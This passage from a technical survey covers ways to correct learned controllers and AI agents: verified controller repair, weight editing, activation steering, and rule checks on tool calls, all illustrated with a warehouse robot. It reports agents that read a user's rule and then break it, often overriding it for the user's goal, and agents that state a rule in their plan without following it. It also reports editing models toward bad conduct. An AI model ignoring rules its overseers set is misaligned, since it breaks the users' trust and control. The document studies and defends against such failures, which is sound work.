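For the underwater vehicle, Lu and colleagues divided the starting states into 2,000 small regions. The verifier proved 141 of them correct, and sampling found failures in 896. The other 963 had neither a proof nor a known failure. Their preservation-first method makes random changes to the weights and keeps a change only if every sampled start in the protected regions still succeeds. At the end, the verifier checks all the regions again.

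With protection, all 141 verified regions passed the final check, and the number of verified regions rose to 173. The same search without protection repaired as many failing regions but lost 9 verified ones. For the car in the valley, the protected search repaired only 23.5% of the failing regions, compared with 36.1% without protection, but it kept all 366 verified regions, while the unprotected search lost 29. The guarantee comes from the final check, so if a protected region failed that check, engineers would have to change the settings and try again.

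| Method | Proved about the repaired cases | Proved about all others |
|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur: smallest weight change | Every listed input, or every point on the listed lines and planes, meets the requirement | Nothing |
| Majd and colleagues: one layer solved again | Every supplied sample meets the requirement | Nothing, unless a verifier confirms a larger set |
| Fu and Li: local patch | Every input in the faulty linear region meets the requirement | Regions that do not touch it are unchanged; adjoining regions that were correct stay correct |
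| Lu and colleagues: protected search | Every start in a region that passes the final check succeeds | The final check shows whether previously verified regions still succeed; nothing for unverified regions |

### Why correct outputs do not guarantee a correct run

Lu and colleagues' verifier checks whole runs, but the other three methods prove properties only of single outputs. For example, a repair might guarantee that the warehouse robot brakes fully whenever it is in the aisle and moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, but the robot would still enter the aisle too fast.

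If engineers know the losing set, they can instead require an action that keeps the robot out of it. This is again a condition on single outputs, but often nobody has computed the set.

Slowing down, like adding a shield to a finished policy, also takes the robot into states the old policy never reached, where the network's other outputs may be poor.

In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict an effect of the robot's actions one step ahead, such as a collision, and adjust the policy until the predictions meet the safety limits on the training data. In a simulated hospital, the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 68.7% to 98.1% after three hours of simulation. Constrained policy optimization took 18 to 25 hours and reached the goal in 93% to 97% of runs, but it had fewer unsafe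 steps. The repair method checks safety only on the training samples, so it doesn't guarantee safety at later steps or in new situations.

### Tracing a failure back to where the controller can prevent it

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) extends provable repair to whole runs. Its method, ReachECO, is named after engineering change orders, the small changes that chip designers make to a finished circuit.

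It requires a controller that divides the state space into finitely many box-shaped *policy cells* and has one fixed action for each. Kresse and colleagues use *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, which engineers train like ordinary networks but run as a circuit of small lookup tables. The repair works as follows:

1. Cover all permitted starting states with boxes. For each box, apply the controller's action and compute a new box that encloses every state the system could be in at the next control step. Compute another enclosure for the states it passes through on the way.
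2. Split the new boxes along the cell borders and repeat. A box fails if the system could pass through a forbidden state on the way to the next step, or could end that step in the part of the losing set found so far.
3. From each failing box, search for other actions. An action counts only if every box it could lead to also has a safe action, for as many steps as required.
4. If no action works, go back to the box one step earlier and require one more safe step.
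5. Choose one action per cell so that all the repairs found so far hold together.
6. Update the controller and resume step 1 from the earliest point that the change affects.

If the boxes at one step all fit inside those of the step before, the controller is safe for unlimited time.

Suppose a control step lasts half a second and the robot drives toward the aisle's border at 2 metres per second, covering 1 metre per step. The analysis first fails 0.5 metres from the border, because the robot will be speeding inside the aisle at the next step. Even if it brakes fully from there, it reaches the border at 1.73 metres per second. If it starts braking one step earlier, at 1.5 metres, it reaches the border at 1 metre per second. If it starts at 2.5 metres, it slows to 0.5 metres per second in three steps, with 0.625 metres to spare, so the repair starts there.

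### When repairs conflict

Each successful search produces a constraint that records every safe continuation the search found. Several constraints can involve the same cell, but each cell can have only one action. If one constraint permits braking or steering left in a cell and another permits braking or steering right, only braking satisfies both. ReachECO gives all the constraints to a solver, which picks one action per cell and prefers actions close to the original ones.

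If no choice satisfies every constraint, ReachECO takes conflicting constraints from the current round and restarts their searches one step earlier, where the system may have more options. A constraint that reaches the start of the run is *anchored*. ReachECO never drops an anchored constraint, but it may drop other constraints from earlier rounds so that an anchored one can be satisfied. If dropping a constraint brings back an old failure, the next forward analysis finds it. If the anchored constraints contradict one another, ReachECO returns "unknown".

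The repaired controller is

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q

where the sum runs over the repaired cells q. The guard g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction stored for that cell. Cells do not overlap, so at most one term is active. In every other cell the sum is zero, and the controller issues exactly the same command as before. The patch needs no fade because the controller already jumps from one cell to the next. The rest of a run can still change, since a robot that brakes in a repaired cell reaches different states afterward.

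### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three results:

- *Soundness.* If ReachECO returns a controller certified for H steps, no run from the permitted starting states enters a forbidden state during those steps. H can be infinite. The proof assumes that the boxes enclose everything the real system can do, so the model of its motion has to be right.
- *Termination.* The procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or with "unknown". This assumes a finite number of cells, actions and steps, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists.
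- *Completeness.* Suppose some controller with the same cells and actions would pass the verifier's checks from every starting box. If the search tries every action, ReachECO then returns a certified controller, though not necessarily that one.

Trying every action usually takes too long, so the experiments use short lists, in one case only full braking. Completeness then holds only if the list includes the actions a safe controller would need. An "unknown" result doesn't show that a safe controller is impossible, because the boxes may be too coarse or the list too short. The repair also isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible, and the solver stops searching for a closer match to the old controller after 60 seconds.

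### Tests on cars and spacecraft

In the cruise-control task, a car must not run into the vehicle ahead. Before repair, five controllers collided in 12% to 33% of test runs. ReachECO certified all five as safe for unlimited time, and none collided afterward. The table compares ReachECO with other repairs. Commands range from −1 to 1, where 1 is full braking.

| Method | Losing set given? | Certified? | States with a changed command | Average change |
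|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, same controller type | Yes | Yes | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE patch, ReLU network | Yes | No | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO | No | Yes | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | No | No | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The share of changed states includes states where the command changed only slightly. The fine-tuned ReLU network with a certificate changed nearly half its commands, but on average by no more than ReachECO did. ReachECO does clearly better on both measures than fine-tuning the same type of controller.

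REASSURE changed the least behavior, but Kresse and colleagues could not certify the result because their verifier does not support the patched network's structure. The comparison is also uneven because the ReLU network that REASSURE repaired needed less fixing. It collided in 12.7% of runs before repair, compared with an average of about 25% for the five other controllers. The patch added 2,350 parameters.

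In another task, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller showed no fault in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the new version passed. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the changed regions, so they can't show whether the analysis found a rare fault there or its boxes included states that the car can never reach.

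A certificate also applies only to the starting states it covers. In a spacecraft-docking task, one controller passed without changes, although it failed in 4.4% of runs from starting states outside the certified region. Another needed corrections in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, but the patch nearly doubled the size of its circuit.

### Where this works

The three tasks each have only two or four state variables. The number of cells multiplies with each added variable, like the number of grid points in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, so the method is far from handling a controller that works directly from camera images. Engineers also have to train the controller in cell form from the start, because ReachECO cannot repair an ordinary network. They also need equations for the system's motion, and Kresse and colleagues worked out the enclosing boxes separately for each task. Those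 equations have no term for disturbances, so engineers would have to enlarge the boxes to account for a wet warehouse floor.

The aisle rule could fit within these limits if a small separate controller sets the robot's speed from its distance to the aisle and its current speed. Engineers could then repair that controller and leave the large navigation network alone. Kresse and colleagues compare the repaired controller to a shield built in advance, which needs no safety calculations while the robot drives. But the repaired controller's guarantee no longer applies if the robot restarts in a state that the certificate does not cover, whereas a shield built from the losing set protects the robot whenever it starts outside that set.

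## Can one behavior be edited inside a large neural model?

ReachECO and the other exact repairs suit small controllers, but many newer robots run on a model with billions of weights. The model takes camera images and a typed instruction and outputs motor commands. For models of this size, researchers have tried *model editing*, which changes a few of a trained model's weights or internal activations to alter one behavior. They first developed the main methods to correct facts in language models and only later tried using them to change how a model acts.

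### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has a feed-forward module that handles each token separately. It turns the token's numbers into a vector k, then multiplies k by a weight matrix W to get v = Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory. The *key* k identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the *value* v carries what the model associates with it, such as Seattle.

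"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. The study scrambled the subject's name in prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points.

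Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name, and average the resulting keys to get k\*.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer when the module outputs it. A penalty discourages changes to what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\* exactly, while the values of other keys change as little as possible in total squared error.

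The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + δ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*), where δ = v\* − Wk\*

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions keys usually point in. The added term is "rank-one", meaning it is one column multiplied by one row.

### Why an edit leaks

If C is the identity matrix, so that no direction is more common than another, the value of any other key k changes by

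δ × (k\*·k) / (k\*·k\*)

If k\* = (1, 0), the key (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length, receives 60% of the change because its dot product with k\* is 0.6. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k\* and receives none.

Suppose these keys stand for places in the warehouse, the layer's output adds to the robot's speed, and the robot drives everywhere at 2 metres per second before the edit. Aisle 7 has the key (1, 0), and the edit lowers the speed there by 1.5, to 0.5 metres per second. If aisle 8 has the key (0.6, 0.8), the robot also slows there, by 0.9, to 1.1 metres per second. In dim light, aisle 7 might have the key (0.8, −0.6). The robot would then slow by only 1.2, to 0.8 metres per second, which is above the limit.

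So the scope of the edit depends on how the model represents situations, because the formula uses the model's keys and not the map. If the keys for two aisles are nearly parallel, an edit to one will also affect the other, even though the reviewer sees two aisles with different numbers.

Because the edit minimizes total error, the matrix C reduces leakage where keys are common but can increase it elsewhere. Suppose the average squared size of keys is ten times as large along aisle 8's direction as at right angles to it. Aisle 8 then receives about 9% of the change and slows only to 1.87 metres per second. But a packing area with the key (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged, receives −64% of the change, so the model would set the speed there to 2.96 metres per second, faster than the robot can drive.

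Meng and colleagues measured leakage with CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. After each single edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer, whether it gave the same answer to a reworded question, and whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
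| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME did far better than fine-tuning at changing the fact without changing its neighbours. But all the methods scored almost the same on an older benchmark that checks an unrelated fact after each edit, because unintended changes mostly affect related subjects.

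The results may not carry over to a rule about speed in a particular place, because Meng and colleagues did not test spatial, numerical or logical knowledge. They also found that the model stores a fact separately in each direction, so editing "the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" does not change "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

### Edits with a built-in boundary

One way to confine an edit is to store it as an exception outside the weights. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) add a list of entries to one layer, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model made a mistake, and the value is trained to produce the right answer. When a new input arrives, GRACE finds the nearest stored key. If the input lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output.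 Otherwise the layer runs as before.

GRACE can change an entry's radius as corrections arrive. If a new mistake lies close to an existing entry and needs the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius. If it needs a different answer, GRACE gives the old and new entries each a radius of half the distance between them.

By construction, the model computes exactly what it did before for inputs outside every radius. But this doesn't guarantee that each radius covers the right inputs. In the warehouse example, the key for aisle 7 in dim light is 0.63 away from the edited key, and the key for aisle 8 is 0.89 away. A radius of 0.7 gets both right. With 0.5 the robot drives too fast through the dim aisle, and with 0.9 it drives too slowly through aisle 8. If the two distances were swapped, no single radius would work.

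In one test, Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected a small question-answering model 1,000 times. The model then scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, and its score on its original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. GRACE stored only 137 entries, which means many corrections covered more than one question. In another test, on sorting US Supreme Court documents by topic, accuracy on older cases fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Since GRACE changes nothing outside the radii, the new errors must come from documents that fell inside a radius.

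Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do change the weights, but only in directions that preserved inputs don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P with PK₀ = 0. The method then adds ΔP to the weights instead of an unrestricted change Δ, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Every sampled key keeps its old value, however large the edit is. The same holds for any weighted sum of sampled keys, so the protection extends to many inputs outside the sample.

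In two dimensions, protecting aisle 8 leaves (0.8, −0.6) as the only free direction. An edit that keeps its full effect in aisle 7 must change the value of a key (x, y) by δ(x − 0.75y), which is zero for aisle 8. If the packing area also needed protection, no free direction would remain, so no edit would be possible. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so more of them can be protected while still allowing an edit.

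The table compares the commanded speeds, in metres per second, leaving out the terms that AlphaEdit adds to keep its updates small.

| Situation | Key | ROME, C = identity | AlphaEdit, aisle 8 protected | GRACE, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 7 as reviewed | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aisle 7 in dim light | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Aisle 8 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Packing area | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

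ROME guarantees the new value for one averaged key but does not bound the change for any other key. AlphaEdit guarantees that the protected keys and their combinations keep their old values, but the values for unprotected keys can change more than they would under ROME. GRACE's guarantee covers everything outside the radii. None of these guarantees is stated in terms of the robot's actions or covers a whole run.

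AlphaEdit's guarantee is also only approximate in practice. With 100,000 sampled keys, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat barely used directions as free. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, a language model with 8 billion weights, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, but its score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many facts, scored lower on both, at 65.7% and 51.6%.

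Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same editing scores on the original models. They point out that the proof assumes the method has found the right key and covers only the sample collected at the start. AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer models, and performance declined after about 5,000 successive edits.

### Editing conduct instead of facts

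Correcting an agent means changing what it does, so fact-editing methods need a different target. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the subject of a fact with a scenario and the answer with an action. In one scenario, a student discusses who did what in a group project, and the edit determines whether the model shares the credit or exaggerates its own part. A second type of edit changes the model's moral judgment of an action.

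Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets in three tiers: everyday social norms, fairly clear moral judgments, and dilemmas without an obvious answer. They compared three methods on nine models with public weights:

- ROME
- FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning
- in-context editing, which leaves the weights alone and puts the desired behavior in the prompt

The efficacy score is the percentage of edited scenarios in which the model behaves as intended. ROME and FT-M scored consistently high for edits toward both good and bad conduct, while in-context editing was less reliable. On 20 proprietary models, where only in-context editing was possible, edits toward good conduct worked much better than edits toward bad conduct.

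The edits changed the model's judgments beyond the scenarios they targeted. Huang and colleagues made one edit at a time and then measured *moral accuracy*, the share of scenarios that the model judges correctly, across the benchmark. Single edits shifted it in all three tiers, and ROME and FT-M generally shifted it more than in-context editing did. The paper presents these wider effects as both an opportunity and a danger. But its definition of a successful edit requires the answers to all other inputs to stay the same, so even a shift toward better conduct violates that requirement.

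Ordinary regression tests would have missed the shift. With LLaMA3, average scores on general knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning changed by at most 1.2 percentage points after editing. Similarly, a warehouse that tested an edited robot only on delivery accuracy and battery use could miss that it had become overly cautious in every aisle.

Most of these tests consist of a short text and one question about it. Even the scenes from text adventure games are excerpts for the model to judge. No test has an agent carry out a long task, so high efficacy on BehaviorBench is weak evidence that an edited agent would keep to a correction throughout one.

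### Turning up "slow" in a robot model

Some robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a model of images and text that developers have trained to output robot movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for directions inside such models that correspond to speed.

They used the fact that a feed-forward module outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of the matrix W from earlier. The input determines only the weights. Each vector, when passed through the model's final step, favors certain words. For example, one favored "slow", "slowest" and "calm", and another favored "fast" and "quickly". Such word patterns remained after robot training, even though the trained model outputs only movements.

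To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues picked a group of vectors with a common theme and fixed their weights in the sum at a chosen number for every input. This method, called *activation steering*, needs no training, and switching it off restores the original model exactly.

Researchers steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, during ten long household tasks in simulation. The robot's hand moved 27.73% farther on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. Both versions were steered, so this difference doesn't measure how much the "slow" vectors reduced the original speed.

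The test on a real arm used a second model, π₀-FAST. The researchers first trained it on 120 recordings of the arm moving a toy seal to a plate at three speeds, without labelling the speeds. Activating six vectors that favored words such as "slow" and "safe" then produced the slowest movements of any version. "Fast" vectors made little difference from the unsteered model, perhaps because it was already fast. Random vectors also had little effect, and adding "slow safe" to the instruction worked less well than steering.

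But the arm never moved under the "slow" setting in this test. At each step, the computer calculated the action each version would take, and the arm carried out only the unsteered one. The result shows that steering changes the next command in situations the unsteered robot reaches, but not what happens when the steered robot continues from its own slower positions. A separate test of lifting height ran each version in full, and the "low" setting produced the lowest paths.

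### From a general setting to a regional rule

The "slow" setting applies everywhere, so leaving it on slows the robot throughout the warehouse, but without it the robot speeds in aisle 7. To follow the reviewer's correction, the software needs a separate test, such as whether the robot's map position is in the aisle or on the approach to it. The software then turns steering on when the test is true and, like a shield, leaves the model's commands alone elsewhere.

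The steering strength also doesn't specify a speed. If a given strength lowers the robot's speed by a quarter, the robot still crosses the aisle at 1.5 metres per second, three times the limit. Engineers could raise the strength until the logged speed falls to 0.5, but a different load or camera view might change the effect. Once the software can locate the robot, a shield can guarantee the speed limit, which steering can't. Steering seems more useful for requests that are hard to write as a formula, such as "handle these boxes gently".

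Even then, the group of vectors may not mean what its words suggest. Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group can combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

### Do these models contain separate controls?

Activation steering works best if a model has distinct internal controls for speed, place and goal. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (March 2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang tested how five vision-language-action models organize movement. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them while the model had a different scene and instruction.

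With the model π₀.₅, the robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of episodes. With SmolVLA, it did so in 52.1%. On a real arm running π₀.₅, the researchers also moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs with inserted activations, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block. Without the inserted activations, it went to the new position.

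The inserted activations therefore encoded a path to particular coordinates, with no adjustment for what the cameras showed. Someone who copied activations from a slow crossing of aisle 7 might copy the route along with the speed. Häon and colleagues' method avoids that particular risk because it selects vectors by the words associated with them, not from recorded runs.

Grant and colleagues broke the models' activations down into thousands of features, linked some of them to concepts, and removed these one at a time. Depending on the model, removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, probably because several features carry the same concept. But in most layers of the movement-generating parts of π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. Neither result is what we would expect if each feature independently controlled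 one behavior.

Steering also disrupted some models more than others. Reversing features at three times their normal strength lowered the success rate by 84 percentage points for π₀.₅ but by only 6 for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. A strength that is safe on one robot could disable another that runs a different model.

The strongest evidence for usable controls comes from edits that set a robot's goal. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction in an early layer of π₀.₅. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction of the same size. Four of the five models responded to some edit of this type. The edit only restored tasks the model could already do, and no instruction ever contradicted it.

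The most relevant evidence for a correction tied to a place is about direction words. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions given to π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7 and traced the effects through the layers that generate movements. Swapping "left" for "right" had some of the largest effects on GR00T's output but hardly changed the overall pattern of its activations. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that the model represents direction words very close together.

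If the same is true of an editing method's keys, "the left aisle" and "the right aisle" would have almost the same key. ROME would then slow the robot in both aisles, and GRACE would need a very small radius to tell them apart. A test of an edit to aisle 7 should therefore start with the aisle next to it and with aisle 7 in the opposite direction, before moving on to randomly chosen parts of the warehouse.

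## How do corrections become rules for agents that use software tools?

Engineers can correct many language-model agents without changing the model's weights or activations. These agents act by calling *tools*, which are functions in ordinary software that send an email, delete a file or change a booking. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and a surrounding program runs the call. The call has no effect until then, so the program can first inspect it and refuse or change it.

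Suppose the warehouse uses such an agent as a dispatcher. It reads incoming orders and sends out robots through the fleet software, with calls such as

`dispatch_robot(robot=12, route="dock, aisle 7, packing", aisle_speed=2.0)`

The speed is a labeled number that any program can read. A reviewer who reads the dispatcher's log and writes "slower in aisle 7" is asking to lower that number.

### Trigger, condition, action

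Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. In its style, the aisle rule might look like this:

```
rule @slow_in_aisle_7
trigger
    dispatch_robot
check
    route_enters_aisle_7
    aisle_speed_above(0.5)
enforce
    set_aisle_speed(0.5)
end
```

The trigger names the event that activates the rule. The check lists *predicates*, which are short functions that return true or false, and the rule takes effect only if they all return true. The last part lowers the speed and leaves the rest of the call unchanged, as a good shield would. An engineer still has to program the predicates.

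AgentSpec can also stop the agent, ask a person for approval, or tell the language model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is the weakest of these responses because the outcome depends on the model again.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot. With the rules on, it carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test shows that their rule language can express such rules but doesn't show whether the rules would catch a new hazard. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from examples, 95.6% of what they blocked was hazardous, but they caught only 71.0% of the hazards. Hand-written rules can also block too much. In tests with a coding agent, they flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers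 judged harmless.

### Remembering a correction is not obeying it

Writing the correction down for the model to read is easier. Many developers keep a file of instructions that their coding agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such files from 268 software projects with the changes that agents later made. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others practically never.

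Agents that break a rule have often read it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents in realistic work environments, and in 99.1% of 1,016 violations, the rule had appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. In 87 of 98 violations examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often overrode the rule in favor of the user's goal.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of reminder help. They collected 142 corrections from two months of one person's work with coding agents and set aside 19 tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

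| What the agent had | Checks passed, average of six models |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with compiled checks | 70.1% |

Leaving out the irrelevant rules made almost no difference, so a crowded prompt was probably not the main problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it.

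Compiled checks raised compliance by 16 percentage points over the same rules written as text. Part of that gain may come from clearer instructions, because the compiled rules also stated when each one applied and what counted as a violation. The exact percentages reflect the habits of a single user.

### From a remark to a check

TellOnce, the system in that paper, turns remarks into checks without changing the model. It works in five steps, shown here with the dispatcher:

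1. *Detect a lasting correction.* A language model decides whether a message should affect future tasks. "Take this load through aisle 7 slowly" applies to one job, while "from now on, go slower in aisle 7" should become a rule.
2. *Extract the scope.* The system records the requested behavior, where it applies, and any conditions and exceptions. It must support these with exact quotations from the user. If the behavior or its scope remains unclear, it creates no rule.
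3. *Reconcile it with older rules.* The system may keep, revise or replace an existing rule, or add a new one. If the reviewer later writes "empty robots can do 1 metre per second there", this should become an exception to the aisle rule, not a second rule that contradicts it. The system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
4. *Compile a check.* If code can decide whether the agent complied, the check is code. If not, it is a set of instructions for a language model that acts as judge. A clear rule without a reliable check remains a written reminder, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
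5. *Test the check.* The system generates three to nine examples in which the agent obeys the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels them without seeing the intended answers. The check goes into use only if the labels agree and the check itself gets every example right. The system can revise a failed check up to three times.

The code checks in step 4 can only require certain fields in a structured reply, enforce a word limit, or compare one field with a fixed value, and they only handle rules without conditions or exceptions. The rule "At most 0.5 metres per second in aisle 7" has a condition, so TellOnce would give it to a language-model judge, even though a few lines of ordinary code could check it exactly.

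Zhou and colleagues also tested the steps separately. Given 192 instructions, the system rejected all 48 that applied to only one task and held back all 24 that were unclear about when they applied. It kept 113 of the 120 lasting ones, but captured the full meaning of only 105. In another test, 19 of 31 rules concerned behavior that nobody could reliably judge from the available record, and the system correctly built no check for them. For 8 of the other 12, it produced a check that passed all its examples.

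### Violations that remain on new tasks

In the main experiment, simulated users corrected three models during practice tasks. The researchers then froze the learned rules and gave the models new tasks without further corrections. One benchmark, ClawArena, has long tasks in which the available information keeps changing. The other is the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences.

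| Benchmark and model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

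TellOnce had fewer violations than the three competing memory systems in every row, with similar task scores. With TellOnce, between 12.6% and 68.8% of questions still had a violation. In five of the six rows, most of the improvement came from showing the agent the learned rules as text. The checks added 15 to 16 percentage points to the improvement on ClawArena and less than 3 on MemoryArena.

The system lets some violations through in three ways. A language model selects the rules that seem relevant, and the system never checks the rules it misses. The model found 93.3% of the applicable rules when the library held 47 rules, and 80.0% when it held 497. If the judge lacks evidence, it answers "unknown", which doesn't block anything. The system also asks for at most three revisions per user message, then only records any remaining violations.

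The true rates may be higher still. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the agents' behavior during the tasks and scored the violations afterward, so it could have missed the same violations both times.

### Revising a rule from labeled runs

A written rule may block harmless actions or miss harmful ones, and reviewers often notice this only case by case. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, use such judgments to revise existing rules. Their system starts from rules written by experts and recorded runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe, and it repeats four steps:

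1. Apply the current rules to every run and collect the mistakes, which are unsafe runs the rules missed and safe runs they blocked.
2. Search for a small combination of predicates that separates the missed runs from the wrongly blocked ones.
3. Turn the result into candidate edits, such as an extra condition, an exception or a new branch.
4. Test each candidate on all the labeled runs and keep the best one if it improves the score. Otherwise stop.

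One of the paper's examples starts with a rule that blocks every destructive command. It also blocks the deletion of temporary files, which people had labeled safe, so the system adds an exception:

block if the command is destructive **and** does not target a temporary file

The revised rule still misses deletions through `shutil.rmtree`, a function in the programming language Python that removes a whole folder. A second revision adds a branch:

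block if (the command is destructive **and** does not target a temporary file) **or** it uses `shutil.rmtree`

Four cases show the effect of the two revisions.

| Action | Original rule | With the exception | With the new branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary file by a listed command | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete customer records by a listed command | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
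| Delete a project folder with `shutil.rmtree` | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Delete a temporary folder with `shutil.rmtree` | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The last row is a new false alarm, because the exception applies only to the first branch. AutoSpec could fix this in another round only if someone had labeled such a run. The exception could also be too broad. If the temporary-file predicate returns true whenever *any* file in a command is temporary, the rule would allow a command that deletes the customer records along with one temporary file.

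The paper scores its rules by F1, which combines two quantities. *Precision* P is the share of blocked runs that were really unsafe, and *recall* R is the share of unsafe runs that the rules blocked. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On 291 runs, 191 from coding agents and 100 from simulated household robots, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.98 for code and from 0.49 to 0.93 for the robots. It is safer to treat these as scores on data the system had already used, although the paper describes them as results on unseen runs. They equal the scores it reports for the runs used in the revisions, and the counts for the robots add up to all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset.

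In a separate test, Ma and colleagues revised the rules on 70% of the tasks and tested them on the other 30%. F1 on the unseen tasks was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robots. The robot rules missed 11% of the unsafe runs, and one alarm in five was false. The code score may also be inflated, because the researchers generated the safe programs with instructions to avoid triggering the security predicates that the rules are built from.

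A high F1 score is not a guarantee, partly because it mixes two kinds of error. A rule set scores 0.93 if it never raises a false alarm but misses 13% of unsafe runs, and also if it catches every unsafe run but 13% of its alarms are false. For deleting files, most reviewers would much prefer the second rule set. Even a perfect score covers only the labeled runs. If none of them had used `shutil.rmtree`, the rule with the exception could have scored 1.0 while allowing an agent to delete a project folder.

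### Asking a person to approve each rule

In *AGENT GYM*, Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) put an expert in charge of every new rule. Their system, built at Google Cloud, corrects an agent that processes invoices. The expert describes a mistake in plain language, and a language model drafts a rule with precise conditions. Ordinary code then tests whether the rule has a valid format, whether it matches the case the expert complained about, and whether it matches any other cases in a sample of past ones.

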